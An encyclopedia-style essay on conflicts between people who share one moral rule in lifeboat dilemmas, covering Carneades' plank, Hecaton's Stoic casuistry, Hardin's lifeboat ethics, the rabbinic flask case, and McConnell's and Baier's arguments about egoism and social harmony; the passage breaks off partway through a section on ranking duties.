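# Conflicts between agents who share the same moral rule in lifeboat dilemmas

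## What is a conflict between people who follow the same moral rule?

A lifeboat dilemma is a situation in which several people are in mortal danger and the means of rescue cannot save all of them. In one of the oldest, the plank case, two shipwrecked people swim to a plank that can keep only one of them afloat, and the other will drown. The case is traditionally credited to Carneades, a Greek sceptic of the second century BC, and Cicero later discussed a version in which both swimmers are wise men. Many writers have used it to ask whether one swimmer may push the other off. The swimmers can be in conflict even if both live by the same moral rule, understand it equally well and fully intend to keep it. They don't disagree about right and wrong, but each needs the plank to survive and only one can have it.

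The conflict arises partly because the plank can't be shared. Two hungry people can divide a loaf, and two cold people can take turns with a blanket, but half a plank saves nobody. The shortage is also of an unusual kind, which political theorists call extreme scarcity, where no distribution could meet everyone's basic needs. Under moderate scarcity, a better distribution could meet them. *Lifeboats and their problems* (Armstrong, 2025) places lifeboats under extreme scarcity, which is why stories about them so often end in a vote or a drawing of lots. The conflict also requires that both people follow the same moral rule. Without a shared rule, the plank case is a fight over a scarce thing between two people who may have nothing in common.

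*Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell, 1988) defines an interpersonal moral conflict as a situation in which one person ought to do act A, another person ought to do act B, each is able to do their own act, and A and B cannot both happen. In the plank case, A is the first swimmer taking the plank and B is the second swimmer taking it. McConnell adds that the same moral theory must generate both requirements. Two enemy soldiers may each feel bound to kill the other, but if their duties come from opposing moral codes, the conflict is between the codes. Each soldier can say that the other's code is mistaken, and if one of them is right, the conflict has an answer. The soldiers would meet McConnell's definition only if a single code, such as "fight for your own country", bound them both.

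McConnell's example of a conflict under one rule is deliberately minor. Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter a particular doll for her birthday tomorrow, and the only shop that stocks it has one left. The rule that people should keep such promises requires each of them to buy it. Ranking moral rules by importance doesn't help, because only one rule is involved. Sally and Frank know nothing of each other, so a defender of the rule can blame the conflict on ignorance. That explanation doesn't work for the two swimmers and the plank, because the swimmers can see each other. McConnell says a moral theory has social harmony if it never produces such conflicts, and he doubts that any plausible theory has this property in full.

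Philosophers have written far more about dilemmas within one person than about conflicts between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* takes its hardest example from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi camp tells Sophie that one of her two children will live and that she must choose which; if she refuses, both will die. As in the plank case, a single precept equally supports two incompatible actions, but here one person decides for both sides. Some philosophers therefore hold that her duty is disjunctive, meaning that she ought to save one child or the other and does no wrong whichever she saves. Most people readily accept this for a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers.

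Neither swimmer at the plank is in the rescuer's position. It may well be true that one of them should take the plank, but neither can carry that out as an instruction, because each controls only his own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the more general point that a person can choose her own act, whereas it is hard to see who could choose a compound act by two otherwise unrelated people. In many lifeboat puzzles in ethics, an outsider assigns the last seat. Those puzzles are about how to choose between people, so they belong with the rescuer's case.

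### Duties, permissions and rights

Whether the swimmers are in an interpersonal moral conflict depends on whether their rule states an obligation or a permission. An obligation is a requirement that it is wrong to ignore, such as a lifeguard's obligation to go in after a swimmer in distress. An act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it, so a holidaymaker on the same beach may swim or stay dry. An act is supererogatory if it is good beyond what duty requires, as when a holidaymaker risks his life in heavy surf for a stranger. Letting go of the plank so that the other swimmer can live may be supererogatory, unless the shared rule makes it a duty.

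If the rule obliges each swimmer to save his own life, at least one of them will fail to do what he ought to do, however hard he tries, so McConnell's definition applies. If the rule only permits each to save himself, they may struggle just as fiercely and one will still drown, but he will not have failed in any duty.

The word "right" is also ambiguous. A claim-right consists in another person's duty towards its holder. If Ann lends Ben ten pounds, her claim-right to the money is his duty to pay her back. Permissions often come without such a duty. If two drivers head for the last free parking space, neither has a duty to the other to slow down, and each has what philosophers call a naked liberty to take it. If Ann has rented the space, she has a protected permission, because she may park there and other drivers have a duty to leave it clear. A survivor who insists that he had a right to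 the plank may therefore mean only that he did no wrong in reaching for it, or he may mean that the other swimmer had a duty to leave it alone. The second claim is much stronger, and the other swimmer could make it too under the same rule.

People who follow the same moral rule can conflict if the rule is agent-relative, meaning that it gives each person a different aim. If two fathers on a sinking ship both follow the rule "save your own child" and the lifeboat has one place left, they become opponents because each must try to get the place for his own child. An agent-neutral rule, such as "save as many lives as possible", gives both fathers the same aim, which is to fill the boat. By that rule's standard, neither father loses anything if the other's child gets the place.

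Agent-neutral rules therefore offer a partial escape from the plank case. Two swimmers who both want to save as many lives as possible agree that one survivor is better than none, but they have no indication of which of them it should be. If both let go out of devotion to the rule, or both hang on until the plank sinks, both die, which is the outcome they were trying to avoid.

The last two terms, "justified" and "excused", describe how an act is judged afterwards. A justified act was not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, has to amputate his leg with too little anaesthetic. She inflicts terrible pain but does nothing wrong. An excused act was wrong, but others do not blame or punish the person for it. A man who reveals an innocent neighbour's hiding place under torture has wronged the neighbour, but few people would blame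 him.

Saying that the survivor of the plank should go free therefore leaves open whether he did wrong. His distress does not settle the matter either. The medic will feel intense regret over what she did, but remorse also includes the belief that one has acted wrongly. Both feelings can be strong, so a survivor who cannot sleep for years may be suffering from either.

### Equal and unequal positions

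In the usual telling of Carneades' case, one sailor reaches the plank first and the other pushes him off it. The case is asymmetrical because one person already holds the plank, and a rule can be based on that difference. Under "whoever gets there first keeps it", the first sailor may hold on and the second must stay away. Both can obey this rule without coming into conflict, although one of them dies. A rule could also be based on other differences, such as who owns the plank, who has small children at home, or whose carelessness sank the ship.

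In a symmetrical case, the two swimmers reach the plank together and are equal in every way that the rule counts as relevant, so it requires the same of both. If it requires each to take the plank, they fight over it and perhaps both drown. If it requires each to give way, the plank drifts off unused. The only good outcome available is for one to hold on and the other to let go, so two people in the same position, with the same rule, have to act differently. Any way they come to do this is a form of symmetry breaking. The simplest is to toss a coin, if they have one and will both abide by the result.

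Symmetry in this sense depends on the rule as much as on the facts. Imagine that one swimmer touches the plank a second before the other. Under a rule of first come, first served, that second decides everything. Under "save as many lives as possible" it has no weight, and the swimmers are exactly as equal as they were before. The same two people in the same water can thus be in an asymmetrical case by one rule and a symmetrical case by another. (Writers on dilemmas also call Sophie's predicament symmetrical, because a single precept generates both of her obligations. Here the word refers to the positions of the people.)

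### Hardin's lifeboat and O'Neill's reply

The expression "lifeboat ethics" comes from a separate debate about food aid and immigration. The American ecologist Garrett Hardin popularized it in *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), a magazine article against food aid and open immigration that compared each rich nation to a lifeboat and the world's poor to swimmers in the sea around it. Fifty people are in a boat with room for ten more, and a hundred swimmers are begging to come aboard. If the fifty take everyone, 150 people crowd into a boat built for 60 and all of them drown, which Hardin calls "complete justice, complete catastrophe." If they take ten, they lose their margin of safety and have to decide which ten. If they take nobody, they survive as long as they guard against boarding parties.

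Hardin favored taking nobody aboard. A month later, he published a longer version of his argument in a scientific journal, *Living on a lifeboat* (Hardin, 1974), where he granted for the sake of argument that this was unjust. He advised anyone who felt guilty about having a seat to get out and give it to a swimmer.

Hardin supported the picture with an argument about population growth. The United States then had 210 million people, and its population was doubling every 87 years. He compared it with a group of poor countries that also had 210 million people in total, but whose population was doubling every 21 years. If the two groups pooled their resources, each American would at first share with one other person. After 87 years there would be 420 million Americans and 3.54 billion others, so each American would be sharing with more than eight people. Hardin concluded that generosity would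 only make the eventual disaster larger.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who then published under the name Nell, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from an equally gloomy forecast. *Lifeboat Earth* (Nell 1975) starts from the premise that people have a right not to be killed unjustifiably, and argues from it to a duty to try to prevent and postpone deaths from famine. If the well-fed do nothing, they will bear some of the blame for those deaths. The premise doesn't depend on generosity or equal shares. It is a familiar claim-right that even people who reject every duty of charity generally accept. The argument depends mostly on the step from killing to famine, since a reader has to agree that letting a preventable famine run its course can amount to killing people without justification. Hardin's passengers believe that they are only declining to help, but on O'Neill's view they are wrong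 wherever they could have prevented the deaths.

Armstrong objects that O'Neill and Hardin both took global shortage for granted. O'Neill expected a future in which the world could not feed everyone, and that forecast proved false. Hardin treated hunger as a matter of arithmetic, but Armstrong argues that the world could meet everyone's basic needs and that its economic and political systems prevent it. Armstrong also objects that Hardin assumed the rich nations simply own what is in their boat, without asking how they came to build it or at whose expense. If Armstrong is right, the lifeboat is a poor model of world hunger. The objection does not apply to the plank case, where the scarcity is stipulated and concerns only one piece of wood.

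Hardin's problem also differs from that of the plank. Owen (2025), in *Lifeboat governance on Spaceship Earth*, points out that Hardin moved from describing the Earth as one vessel to describing states as separate lifeboats. The parties are thus whole nations, and they start in unequal positions, some with seats and some without. Hardin asks what people who are safe owe to people who are not. That is a serious question even if the two groups share no moral rule, and even if the people in the boat are in no danger until they let others in.

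He also thought the danger came from people who break the rules. He wrote that voluntary restraint would work if everyone practised it, but that one selfish person is enough to ruin it. In the plank case, the conflict arises even though everyone follows the rule.

Hardin twice came close to the plank case in passing. He first remarked that a passenger who gives up a seat from guilt will lose it to someone who feels no such guilt, because a swimmer with the same scruples would refuse to climb in. He meant this as a warning that conscience eliminates itself. But if the passenger and swimmer do share the scruple, the seat stays empty and the boat carries one person fewer than it could. He also described a hundred swimmers competing for ten places, and stipulated that their needs are the same. He asked whether the boat should take the first to arrive, the best or the neediest, then went on to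 his next option without answering. The last criterion can hardly help if all the needs are equal.

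## How did ancient writers decide between two equally good people?

Hardin never said how to choose among the swimmers, but Hecaton of Rhodes, a Greek philosopher who lived around 100 BC, had asked and answered similar questions about the plank. He was a Stoic, and the Stoics taught that virtue is the only good. Veillard (2020), in *Hecato of Rhodes and Stoic Casuistry*, counts about thirty books by him, of which only twenty-nine fragments remain. His questions about the plank survive because the Roman statesman Cicero summarized them in 44 BC in the third book of *De Officiis*, a treatise on duty. That book deals with cases where an advantage seems to require doing wrong, and Cicero's rule for them is that nothing morally wrong can really be to anyone's advantage.

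Hecaton collected hard cases and argued both sides of each. He asked whether a good man may let his slaves go hungry when food is expensive, and whether an owner who has to lighten his cargo in a storm should throw out an expensive horse or a cheap slave. Veillard describes him as changing the details of a case step by step, such as who was involved in the plank case, to see whether the rule that solved it still held.

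### Hecaton's three questions

A foolish man has seized a plank from a sinking ship, and a wise man can take it from him. (For the Stoics, a fool was anyone who lacked virtue, however clever.) Hecaton says the wise man must not take it, because that would be unjust.

Hecaton also rejects the shipowner's claim to the plank as his property. He argues that the ship belongs to the passengers until it reaches the port for which they chartered it, so the owner has no more right to take the plank than to throw a passenger overboard at sea. The passenger who has the plank therefore has a claim-right to it, since both the better man and the owner have a duty not to take it from him. The argument about the owner depends on the charter, so it wouldn't obviously cover a passenger who wanted his own wooden chest back.

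Finally, Hecaton considers two wise men with only one small plank. He says that one should give way to the other, and that the man whose life is worth more, either for his own sake or for his country's, should keep the plank. If they are equal in these respects, they still won't fight over it. One of them yields, "as if the point were decided by lot" or they had played odd and even for it (Cicero, translated by Walter Miller, 1913).

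These answers seem to conflict. If the plank should go to the man whose life is more valuable, it is odd that the wise man has to leave it with the fool. The most likely explanation is that the fool is already holding the plank, so the wise man would have to use force, whereas neither of the two wise men has seized it yet. On this reading, a man who already holds the plank may keep it, and the value of a life matters only while nobody has it. Even then, the difference in value is a reason for the less valuable man to give way, never for the other to force him off.

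### Why both men are wise

The third question is the purest version of the plank case because both people are wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) explains that the Stoics thought a human being could in principle become wise, and that a wise person's judgments would all be knowledge, free of false or insecure belief. Two such people share every principle. They can't be mistaken about the situation, as McConnell's two shoppers were about the last doll, and neither will grab the plank out of panic or greed. If they still had a conflict, it would be due only to the shortage of planks, not to ignorance, bad principles or weakness.

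The Stoics also held that virtue has no degrees, so two wise men are exactly equal in the only thing the school counted as good. Veillard finds it amusing that two men about to drown have to politely discuss their respective merits, which are surely the same.

Hecaton's first step still has some use, because the Stoics gave life, health and wealth a lesser kind of value, though they did not call them good. Suppose one of the two men is the only general who can defend a besieged city, and the other has retired to his garden. They are equally virtuous, but the city needs the general more. Both men are wise enough to see this, so the retired man lets go.

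The second step is less clear. Cicero says that one man yields *as if* he had lost a draw, not that the two actually draw lots. The phrase describes how the man yields, without grievance or further struggle, but not how the two decide which of them should do it. Drawing lots would break the symmetry between them, and some modern philosophers have argued for lotteries in such cases. Without a draw, each may reason that he should be the one to yield, and the plank floats away with neither man on it.

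Berthelot (2013), in *A Classical Ethical Problem in Ancient Philosophy and Rabbinic Thought*, refers to a passage in the Greek historian Diodorus about a father and son in such a dilemma. Neither is willing to survive at the other's expense, so both are lost.

Veillard assumes that the wise men would toss a coin or play the finger-flashing game of morra. She also suggests breaking the tie by giving the plank to the man who loves life more. She connects this with the words about a life's value for a man's own sake, and with a remark by Hecaton that the Roman philosopher Seneca quotes. Asked what progress he had made, Hecaton said that he had begun to be a friend to himself. On this view, a wise man who takes more joy in a good life would lose more by drowning.

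The suggestion fits Hecaton's other fragments, but Cicero doesn't mention comparing the two men's love of life in his summary. The comparison also probably couldn't break the tie. If love of life is part of what a man's life is worth for his own sake, Hecaton has already counted it in the first step, so two men who are still equal after that step must love life equally too.

### Carneades and the just man who drowns

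Carneades, who died in 129 or 128 BC, used the example of a shipwreck to attack justice. He headed the Academy, the school Plato founded, when its members specialized in arguing against other people's doctrines. In 155 BC, Athens sent him to Rome as an ambassador. According to tradition, he gave a lecture there in praise of justice and argued against it in a second lecture the next day. The Christian writer Lactantius tells this story in *The Divine Institutes* and reports the second speech.

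The speech begins by claiming that people make laws for their own advantage and that nature drives all animals, including humans, to pursue their own good. It concludes that justice either doesn't exist or is the greatest folly, since a just person harms himself to benefit others. If the Romans wanted to be just, they would have to give back everything they had conquered and live in huts again.

Carneades then turns to private life. A man is selling a house that he alone knows to be infected. He is good but foolish if he tells the buyer, because he will get a low price or no sale, and wise but wicked if he keeps quiet. A defender of justice could reply that a good man can be content with poverty, so Carneades moves to cases where the just man could lose his life. In one, a just man is shipwrecked, someone weaker has already seized a plank, and there are no witnesses. Lactantius reports that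 the just man will push the other off and save himself if he is wise. If he would rather die than use violence, he is "just, but foolish". The same goes for a soldier fleeing a lost battle who could pull a wounded comrade off his horse and ride away.

Carneades describes almost the same scene as Hecaton's first question, and the two men agree about what justice requires. But in Hecaton's version the man who leaves the plank alone is wise and the man holding it is a fool, while Carneades calls the man who leaves it alone the fool. Veillard believes that Carneades reversed the Stoics' vocabulary to attack them, though Lactantius names Plato and Aristotle as Carneades' targets. Carneades was older than Hecaton, so Hecaton may have been answering him.

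The just man isn't in an interpersonal moral conflict with the man on the plank. Justice requires him to leave the other man alone, and it requires nothing incompatible of the other man, who might even be a scoundrel. Carneades' objection is about the burden of obeying the rule, which falls entirely on whoever reaches the plank second. That objection would remain even if people who followed the same rule never came into conflict with each other.

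Lactantius first tries to avoid the case. He says that a truly just man would not be at sea, because he doesn't want foreign goods, and that God would protect him if he were. Then he accepts the case and answers that the just man will die rather than kill. He notes that everyone admires the two Pythagorean friends, one of whom pledged his life to a tyrant as a guarantee that the other would return, while the other came back in time to be executed. Lactantius argues that if it is glorious to die for a friend or for one's word, it can't be foolish to die for one's innocence.

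This is a good reply to anyone who admires the two friends. Lactantius supports it by defining folly as going wrong through ignorance of what is right and good. By that definition no just act can be foolish, and he admits that he has refuted Carneades more by definition than by argument. He also concedes that people who consider only the present life make virtue into folly, because they can't see its eternal rewards. A reader who doesn't expect such rewards still has to answer Carneades.

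It is uncertain how much of this goes back to Carneades, who wrote nothing. His student Clitomachus set out his criticism of the Stoic idea of justice in a book that is now lost. Berthelot says that Cicero used this book for his dialogue *The Republic*, but the relevant passage of the dialogue is also lost. Lactantius, who was born about four hundred years after the embassy to Rome, took the argument from a speech by Cicero's character Furius and was confident that the whole speech was by Carneades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every ancient account of the Roman lectures is much later than the event, some scholars doubt that the lectures took place, and others dispute how much of Furius's speech comes from Carneades. An anonymous ancient commentary on Plato's *Theaetetus* contains a similar shipwreck, so the example may have been in common use among philosophers.

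### Two travellers and one flask

The Sifra, an early rabbinic commentary on Leviticus, and the Babylonian Talmud (Bava Metzia 62a) discuss a similar shortage on dry land. Two people are crossing a desert, and one of them has a flask of water. If both drink, both will die. If only one drinks, he will reach the next settlement. Ben Petura taught that both should drink and die, so that neither has to watch the other's death. Rabbi Akiva, who lived in the first half of the second century AD, disagreed. Leviticus 25:36 commands that your brother shall live "with you", and from these words he concluded that your own life comes first, so the owner of the flask may drink.

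Ben Petura treats the two travellers exactly alike, so both die even though the water could have saved one of them. Berthelot compares his answer with a rabbinic discussion of a group whose attackers offer to spare everyone else if the group hands over one person. The first opinion in that discussion is that all of them should die rather than surrender anyone. The cases aren't quite parallel, since the group would be delivering a man to his killers, while the owner of the flask only keeps what he has.

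The scholar David Novak, whom Berthelot quotes, argues that both rabbis consider all lives equal and disagree only about when that equality means both must die. On his reading, Akiva gives priority to saving a life, even if that means abandoning the other traveller.

Neither rabbi proposes that the owner give all the water to his companion. The Talmud scholar Saul Lieberman explained that the companion would then be in the owner's position and would have to give the water back. If both men followed a rule of giving the water away, they would pass it back and forth until they died of thirst. The Jewish essayist Ahad Ha'am regarded giving the water away as the Christian answer, and held that a person has no more right to ruin his own life for another's sake than to ruin another's life for his own. But Berthelot points out that Lactantius never praises a man for giving up a plank he already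 holds. Lactantius says only that one should die rather than take a plank by force.

Akiva's answer works because only one of the travellers owns the flask. "Your own life comes first" is an agent-relative rule, so the companion can apply it to himself too. But he would have to rob the owner to act on it, and Akiva's ruling allows an owner to keep his water but doesn't permit anyone to steal it.

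If the travellers own the flask jointly, Akiva's principle favors each of them equally. If each drinks only his own half, both die, so the principle leads to the same result as Ben Petura's. If each may drink all of it, they will fight like the two swimmers. Hecaton's solution was for one man to yield, but Lieberman's reading rules this out, because he held that nobody has the right to decide that his own life is less important than another's. Novak's reading implies that one man should drink, since that saves a life, but they would still need a way to choose which one.

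Several scholars have thought that the rabbis took the story from the Stoics. Shlomo Pines suggested that it might come from the sixth book of Hecaton's work on duties, the book that Cicero summarized. Berthelot, who compared the two traditions, doubts that the rabbis knew the Greek debates in such detail. The solutions also differ, since Akiva decides by ownership without asking whose life is worth more, while Hecaton dismisses the shipowner's claim.

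Rabbinic literature considers that question elsewhere. In one Talmudic discussion, the priest anointed to lead the people in war is to be saved before the priest who replaces him in the temple, because the survival of the whole people depends on him. Berthelot notes that the two priests don't debate this themselves. Hecaton's wise men, by contrast, have to judge the value of their own lives while in the water.

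## Which moral rules set their own followers against each other, and is that a defect?

Hecaton's appeal to the more valuable life gives no answer when the two lives are equally valuable, and Rabbi Akiva's principle gives none when the travellers own the flask jointly. Other rules get into difficulty elsewhere. In the table below, two swimmers arrive at the plank at about the same time, both follow the rule on the left, and each knows that the other follows it. (For the second rule, each swimmer is a father with a child in his arms, and the plank can carry one child.)

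| Shared rule | What each swimmer does | Who survives | Can both do what the rule requires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save yourself | Tries to take the plank and keep the other off | The stronger swimmer, or neither if the plank sinks in the struggle | No |
| Save your own child | Tries to put his own child on the plank | One child, or neither | No |
| Always yield to the other | Lets go | Neither | Yes, and both drown |
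| Save the most lives | Wants one of them to take the plank, but has no instruction about which | One, if they find a way to choose; otherwise perhaps neither | Yes, once they have chosen |
| Whoever holds it first keeps it | Holds on if he was first, stays off if he was second | The first to arrive; in a dead heat the rule gives no answer | Yes, except in a dead heat |
| Save the more valuable life | Holds on if his life is worth more, lets go if it is worth less | The more valuable person; between equals the rule gives no answer | Yes, unless they are equal or disagree about their worth |

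"Save yourself" and "always yield to the other" fail in the same way, though one looks selfish and the other saintly, because each works well only when the other person doesn't share it. If a swimmer who follows "save yourself" and one who follows "always yield" reach a plank that can hold only one of them, the first will be on it within seconds, without a struggle. "Always yield" is the deadlier rule to share, because two swimmers who follow it both let go and the plank drifts away, whereas a fight between two who follow "save yourself" may leave one of them holding it.

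Whether "always yield" produces an interpersonal moral conflict depends on what yielding involves. If each swimmer must make sure the other ends up on the plank, only one can succeed, so they have a conflict. If each must only let go, both can do it, so by McConnell's definition they have no conflict, even though both drown. A rule can therefore avoid conflict among its followers and still be useless in an emergency. McConnell gives the example of a theory that required only silence and celibacy, which might never bring people into conflict, however often they met.

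Selfishness isn't the source of the conflict either. Each of the two fathers might gladly drown for his child, but their agent-relative rule still makes them opponents.

Under "save the most lives", what each swimmer should do depends on what he expects of the other. Suppose that one of them thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other will hold on. If he lets go himself, there is a 70 percent chance that somebody survives. If he holds on, the plank supports someone only if the other lets go, and the chance of that is 30 percent. So he should let go. But if the other swimmer has the same evidence about him, he makes the same calculation and lets go too. With the percentages reversed, both would hold on and sink it. At exactly 50 percent, the rule favors neither act. (Two swimmers who reason identically could do better by each choosing at random.)

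The last two rules in the table each rely on a difference between the swimmers, which both must recognize for the rule to prevent a fight. If each sincerely believes that he touched the wood first, they will fight over it even though neither means to break the rule. McConnell accepts that people who share a perfectly harmonious theory may still quarrel because they disagree about facts. He argues that without social harmony, agreeing about the facts wouldn't prevent the conflict.

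### Baier's argument against egoism

"Save yourself" is an application of universal ethical egoism, the theory that each person ought to do whatever best serves his or her own interests. In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), the philosopher Kurt Baier tried to prove that this theory is inconsistent. He imagined two candidates for the presidency of a country, B and K. Each would benefit from winning, but only one can win. Killing K would serve B's interests, so according to egoism B ought to kill him. Staying alive would serve K's interests, so K ought to stop B. Baier argued that if K succeeds, his act is both wrong, because it prevented B from doing his duty, and not wrong, because it was K's own duty, which is a contradiction.

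The weak step in Baier's argument is the claim that K did wrong in preventing B from doing his duty, which egoism doesn't imply. McConnell notes that several critics have pointed out that Baier needs the extra premise that nobody can have a duty to do something that prevents another person from doing his duty. Without it, K did what he ought to have done. An egoist has no reason to accept this premise, since it rules out from the start the kind of conflict that egoism produces.

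Baier later stated the premise openly. In an article of 1973 he called it the Interpersonal Compatibility Requirement: if one person has a moral duty to do an act at a certain time, nobody else can have a moral duty to prevent it at that time. He made it one of four conditions in a broader notion of consistency, and defended it by appealing to what a moral theory is for. A theory that directs people to frustrate each other, he argued, can't be meant to coordinate what they do. (The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd makes the stronger claim that morality can't even permit one person to do what it permits another to prevent.)

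Under a milder principle, if I have a duty to do something, other people have some reason not to prevent me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) mentions this as one possible condition for a theory to count as a moral theory. On the plank, it would give each swimmer some reason to leave the other alone, though his own need to survive might outweigh that reason. Egoism fails even this test, because an egoist gives no weight to another person's duty unless it affects his own interests.

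The philosopher Brian Medlin had attacked egoism on different grounds in 1957, in an argument quoted in Hauptli (2013), *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"*. Medlin believed that our most basic moral principles are neither true nor false. They express our attitudes, and we assert them largely to get other people to share those attitudes. An egoist who tells Tom, Dick and Harry that everyone should look after himself therefore expresses incompatible desires. He wants to come out on top himself and doesn't care about Tom, but he also wants Tom to come out on top and doesn't care about himself. Medlin held that people with incompatible desires don't know what to do, so the principle can't serve as a basic guide to conduct, though he did not call it a contradiction.

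Medlin also asked why an egoist would preach egoism at all, since his converts will pursue their own interests against his. A swimmer who shouts "every man for himself" only encourages his rival. Medlin thought that an egoist who keeps quiet and cares about nobody else has no moral theory and is just indifferent to morals. If the egoist preaches egoism because he thinks everyone will be better off for it, he is a utilitarian without knowing it.

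### The egoist's replies

John Hospers answered Medlin in 1961 that the egoist can avoid incompatible desires by choosing his words carefully. He can tell Tom, Dick and Harry that he hopes each of them tries to win, but not that he hopes each of them wins, since only one can. A neutral spectator might say the same of the players in a game. Hauptli also quotes Hospers's admission that this egoism is somewhat diluted. The comparison also suits the plank badly, because the swimmer is one of the players and can hardly watch the struggle like a spectator.

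The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a better comparison, between a rival egoist and an opponent. Two egoists, A and B, both want to go to a hockey game, and only one seat remains. A thinks B ought to go, since it is in B's interest, but hopes that B won't. This is no odder than thinking an opponent would be wise to adopt a certain strategy while hoping that he doesn't. Jesse Kalin, a defender of egoism, made the point with chess in his essay *In Defense of Egoism*. A player sees that his opponent's bishop can put him in check. He believes his opponent ought to make that move, but sits quietly and hopes his opponent will miss it. Kalin (1971) also addressed Baier's argument directly in *Baier's refutation of ethical egoism*.

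This is a good answer to Medlin for anyone who thinks moral statements can be true or false. "You ought to take the plank" can then be true, and I can believe it without wanting you to take it. Medlin could still insist that moral statements express wishes, but then his argument would persuade only people who already agreed with him.

Egoists have another reply to the objection that their theory requires something impossible, with A and B both in the last seat. Under egoism, A should take the seat and B should take the seat, but the theory doesn't rank outcomes from a neutral point of view, so it doesn't imply that both should end up in it. The two pieces of advice no more contradict each other than the advice two chess coaches give to opposing players.

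Unlike egoism, though, chess has agreed rules that decide who has won and limit what players may do to win. Neither player may knock the other unconscious, for example. Egoism has no such rules apart from the players' own interests, so it can guide each swimmer but can't settle which of them should have the plank. Baier made this complaint in a later work, quoted in a course text from Achieving the Dream, an American education organization. His example is a man whose grandfather is about to disinherit him, and who would gain by killing the grandfather first. If there can be a sound moral guideline for this conflict, presumably one that forbids the killing, egoism can't be sound, because it leaves no room for a guideline with authority over both men.

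This version of Baier's objection is stronger than his proof of inconsistency because it assumes only that morality should be able to settle conflicts of interest, and doesn't depend on calling one act both wrong and not wrong. An egoist can reject that assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the neatest way to do so is to defend egoism as a theory of what people have reason to do rather than as a theory of morality. The swimmers would then have good reasons to fight, but whether either of them was in the right would remain open.

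### Marcus's test of consistency

If conflicting duties in an emergency don't make egoism inconsistent, they don't make other rules inconsistent either. The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a general argument for this in 1980. By her definition, rules are consistent if there is at least one possible world where people could obey all of them in every situation that arose. The rules "always keep moving" and "never move" fail this test because nobody could ever obey both. "Save yourself" passes because, in a world where every ship carries enough planks for everyone on board, all passengers could save themselves without pushing anyone off.

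All six rules in the table pass the test, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The test is easy to pass partly because a possible world may be very unlike ours. As McConnell observes, no theory produces interpersonal conflicts in a world with only one person, or in one where people live so far apart that they never meet.

He doubts that the philosophers who wanted to keep dilemmas out of their theories, such as Kant and John Stuart Mill, were really worried about consistency in this sense. Consider a defense lawyer whose client lies under oath. She has a duty to keep her client's secrets and a duty to be candid with the court, which includes reporting the lie. She could meet both duties in a world where clients never lie, but her client has lied, and she has no single instruction that she can follow. McConnell calls a theory "uniquely action-guiding" if it always gives people such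 an instruction.

A moral theory can give each person clear directions and still set people against each other. Under "save yourself", each swimmer knows what to do. McConnell says that a theory has internal harmony if it never gives one person incompatible duties, and he contrasts this with social harmony between people. He finds it curious that egoism's admirers often praise its internal harmony, because coordinating several people seems just as important for a moral theory as giving one person clear directions.

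### The last doll and act utilitarianism

McConnell turns to act utilitarianism, which gives everyone's interests equal weight, because egoism's conflicts might seem to come from its indifference to other people. Under act utilitarianism, an act is right if its consequences for everybody are at least as good as those of any other act the person could do. Since people can't know all the consequences of their acts, he uses a version that weighs each result they can foresee by how good and how likely it is.

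His main example is Sally and Frank and the last doll in the shop. As far as Sally can foresee, buying the doll is the best thing she can do, because it will keep a promise and delight a child without doing anyone much harm. So by the utilitarian standard she ought to buy it. The same reasoning shows that Frank ought to buy it, but they can't both do so.

He considers three objections. The first is that people shouldn't promise more than they can deliver. But each parent can buy the doll, and in any case a theory has to guide people in the situation they are actually in. The second is that Frank's duty lapses once Sally has bought the doll. But before either had bought it, both had the duty. Third, a utilitarian might say that one of them ought to buy the doll and that it doesn't matter which. But the theory assesses each person's options separately, and each parent's best option is to buy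 the doll.

A utilitarian could avoid the conflict by judging acts by their actual consequences. If Sally is going to get to the shop first, buying the doll isn't among Frank's options, so he has no duty to buy it. McConnell says he isn't convinced that this version removes every conflict, but he gives no example of one that remains, so his case against it is incomplete. He also considers the theory weak for other reasons, which a utilitarian who adopts it only to avoid conflicts would have to accept. Frank, who can't know what Sally will do, couldn't use it to decide whether to set out for the shop.

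The swimmers at the plank know much more than Sally and Frank, but neither swimmer knows what the other will do in the next second. That uncertainty is enough to create a similar problem for "save the most lives", as the calculation with the 70 percent chance showed.

### Why "ought implies can" survives

Many philosophers reject moral dilemmas because of the principle that "ought" implies "can", or that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. For a dilemma within one person, this principle leads to a contradiction when combined with a second, that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Suppose that Sophie ought to save one of her children and also ought to save the other, but can't save both. By the second principle, she ought to save both. By the first, it is false that she ought to, because she can't. To escape the contradiction, a philosopher has to give up one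 of the principles or deny that Sophie has both duties.

The argument doesn't work for Sally and Frank. She ought to buy the doll for her daughter, he ought to buy it for his, and each of them is able to. A contradiction would require somebody to have a duty to bring about both purchases, but no one controls whether both happen. In an example McConnell borrows from the philosopher Holly Smith, it is right for me to return your lost wallet and right for you to thank me, but the two together are not a further act that could be right, because no single person could decide to do both. Interpersonal conflicts are therefore consistent with "ought implies can", and McConnell concludes that they cause less serious problems for moral theory than dilemmas like Sophie's.

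When two evenly matched swimmers reach for the plank, either could still get it, so both have a duty to take it. If one is certain to win, someone could object that the weaker swimmer can't take the plank and so has no duty to, in which case their duties wouldn't conflict.

A group that can make joint decisions may also have a duty that conflicts with a duty of one of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2022 example by Alexander Dietz. A small group has a duty to save two strangers and can succeed only if all its members act together, but one member has a duty to save her own child at the same time. If groups can have duties, two swimmers with enough time to talk might have a duty as a pair to get one of them onto the plank. That duty would still conflict with each swimmer's duty to save himself.

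### Three attempts to remove the conflict

A defender of social harmony has to explain away cases like the last doll. McConnell examines three ways to do this, all of which philosophers had already tried on dilemmas that face a single person.

The most obvious way to resolve these conflicts is to rank duties so that the more important one prevails. John Rawls put his principles of justice in such an order, and Alan Donagan argued that moral systems like Kant's don't allow people to fulfill some duties by violating others. Ranking can settle many conflicts between different duties. But it can't help when both duties come from the same rule, as two conflicting promises do, or when people discover the conflict only after one of them has acted.

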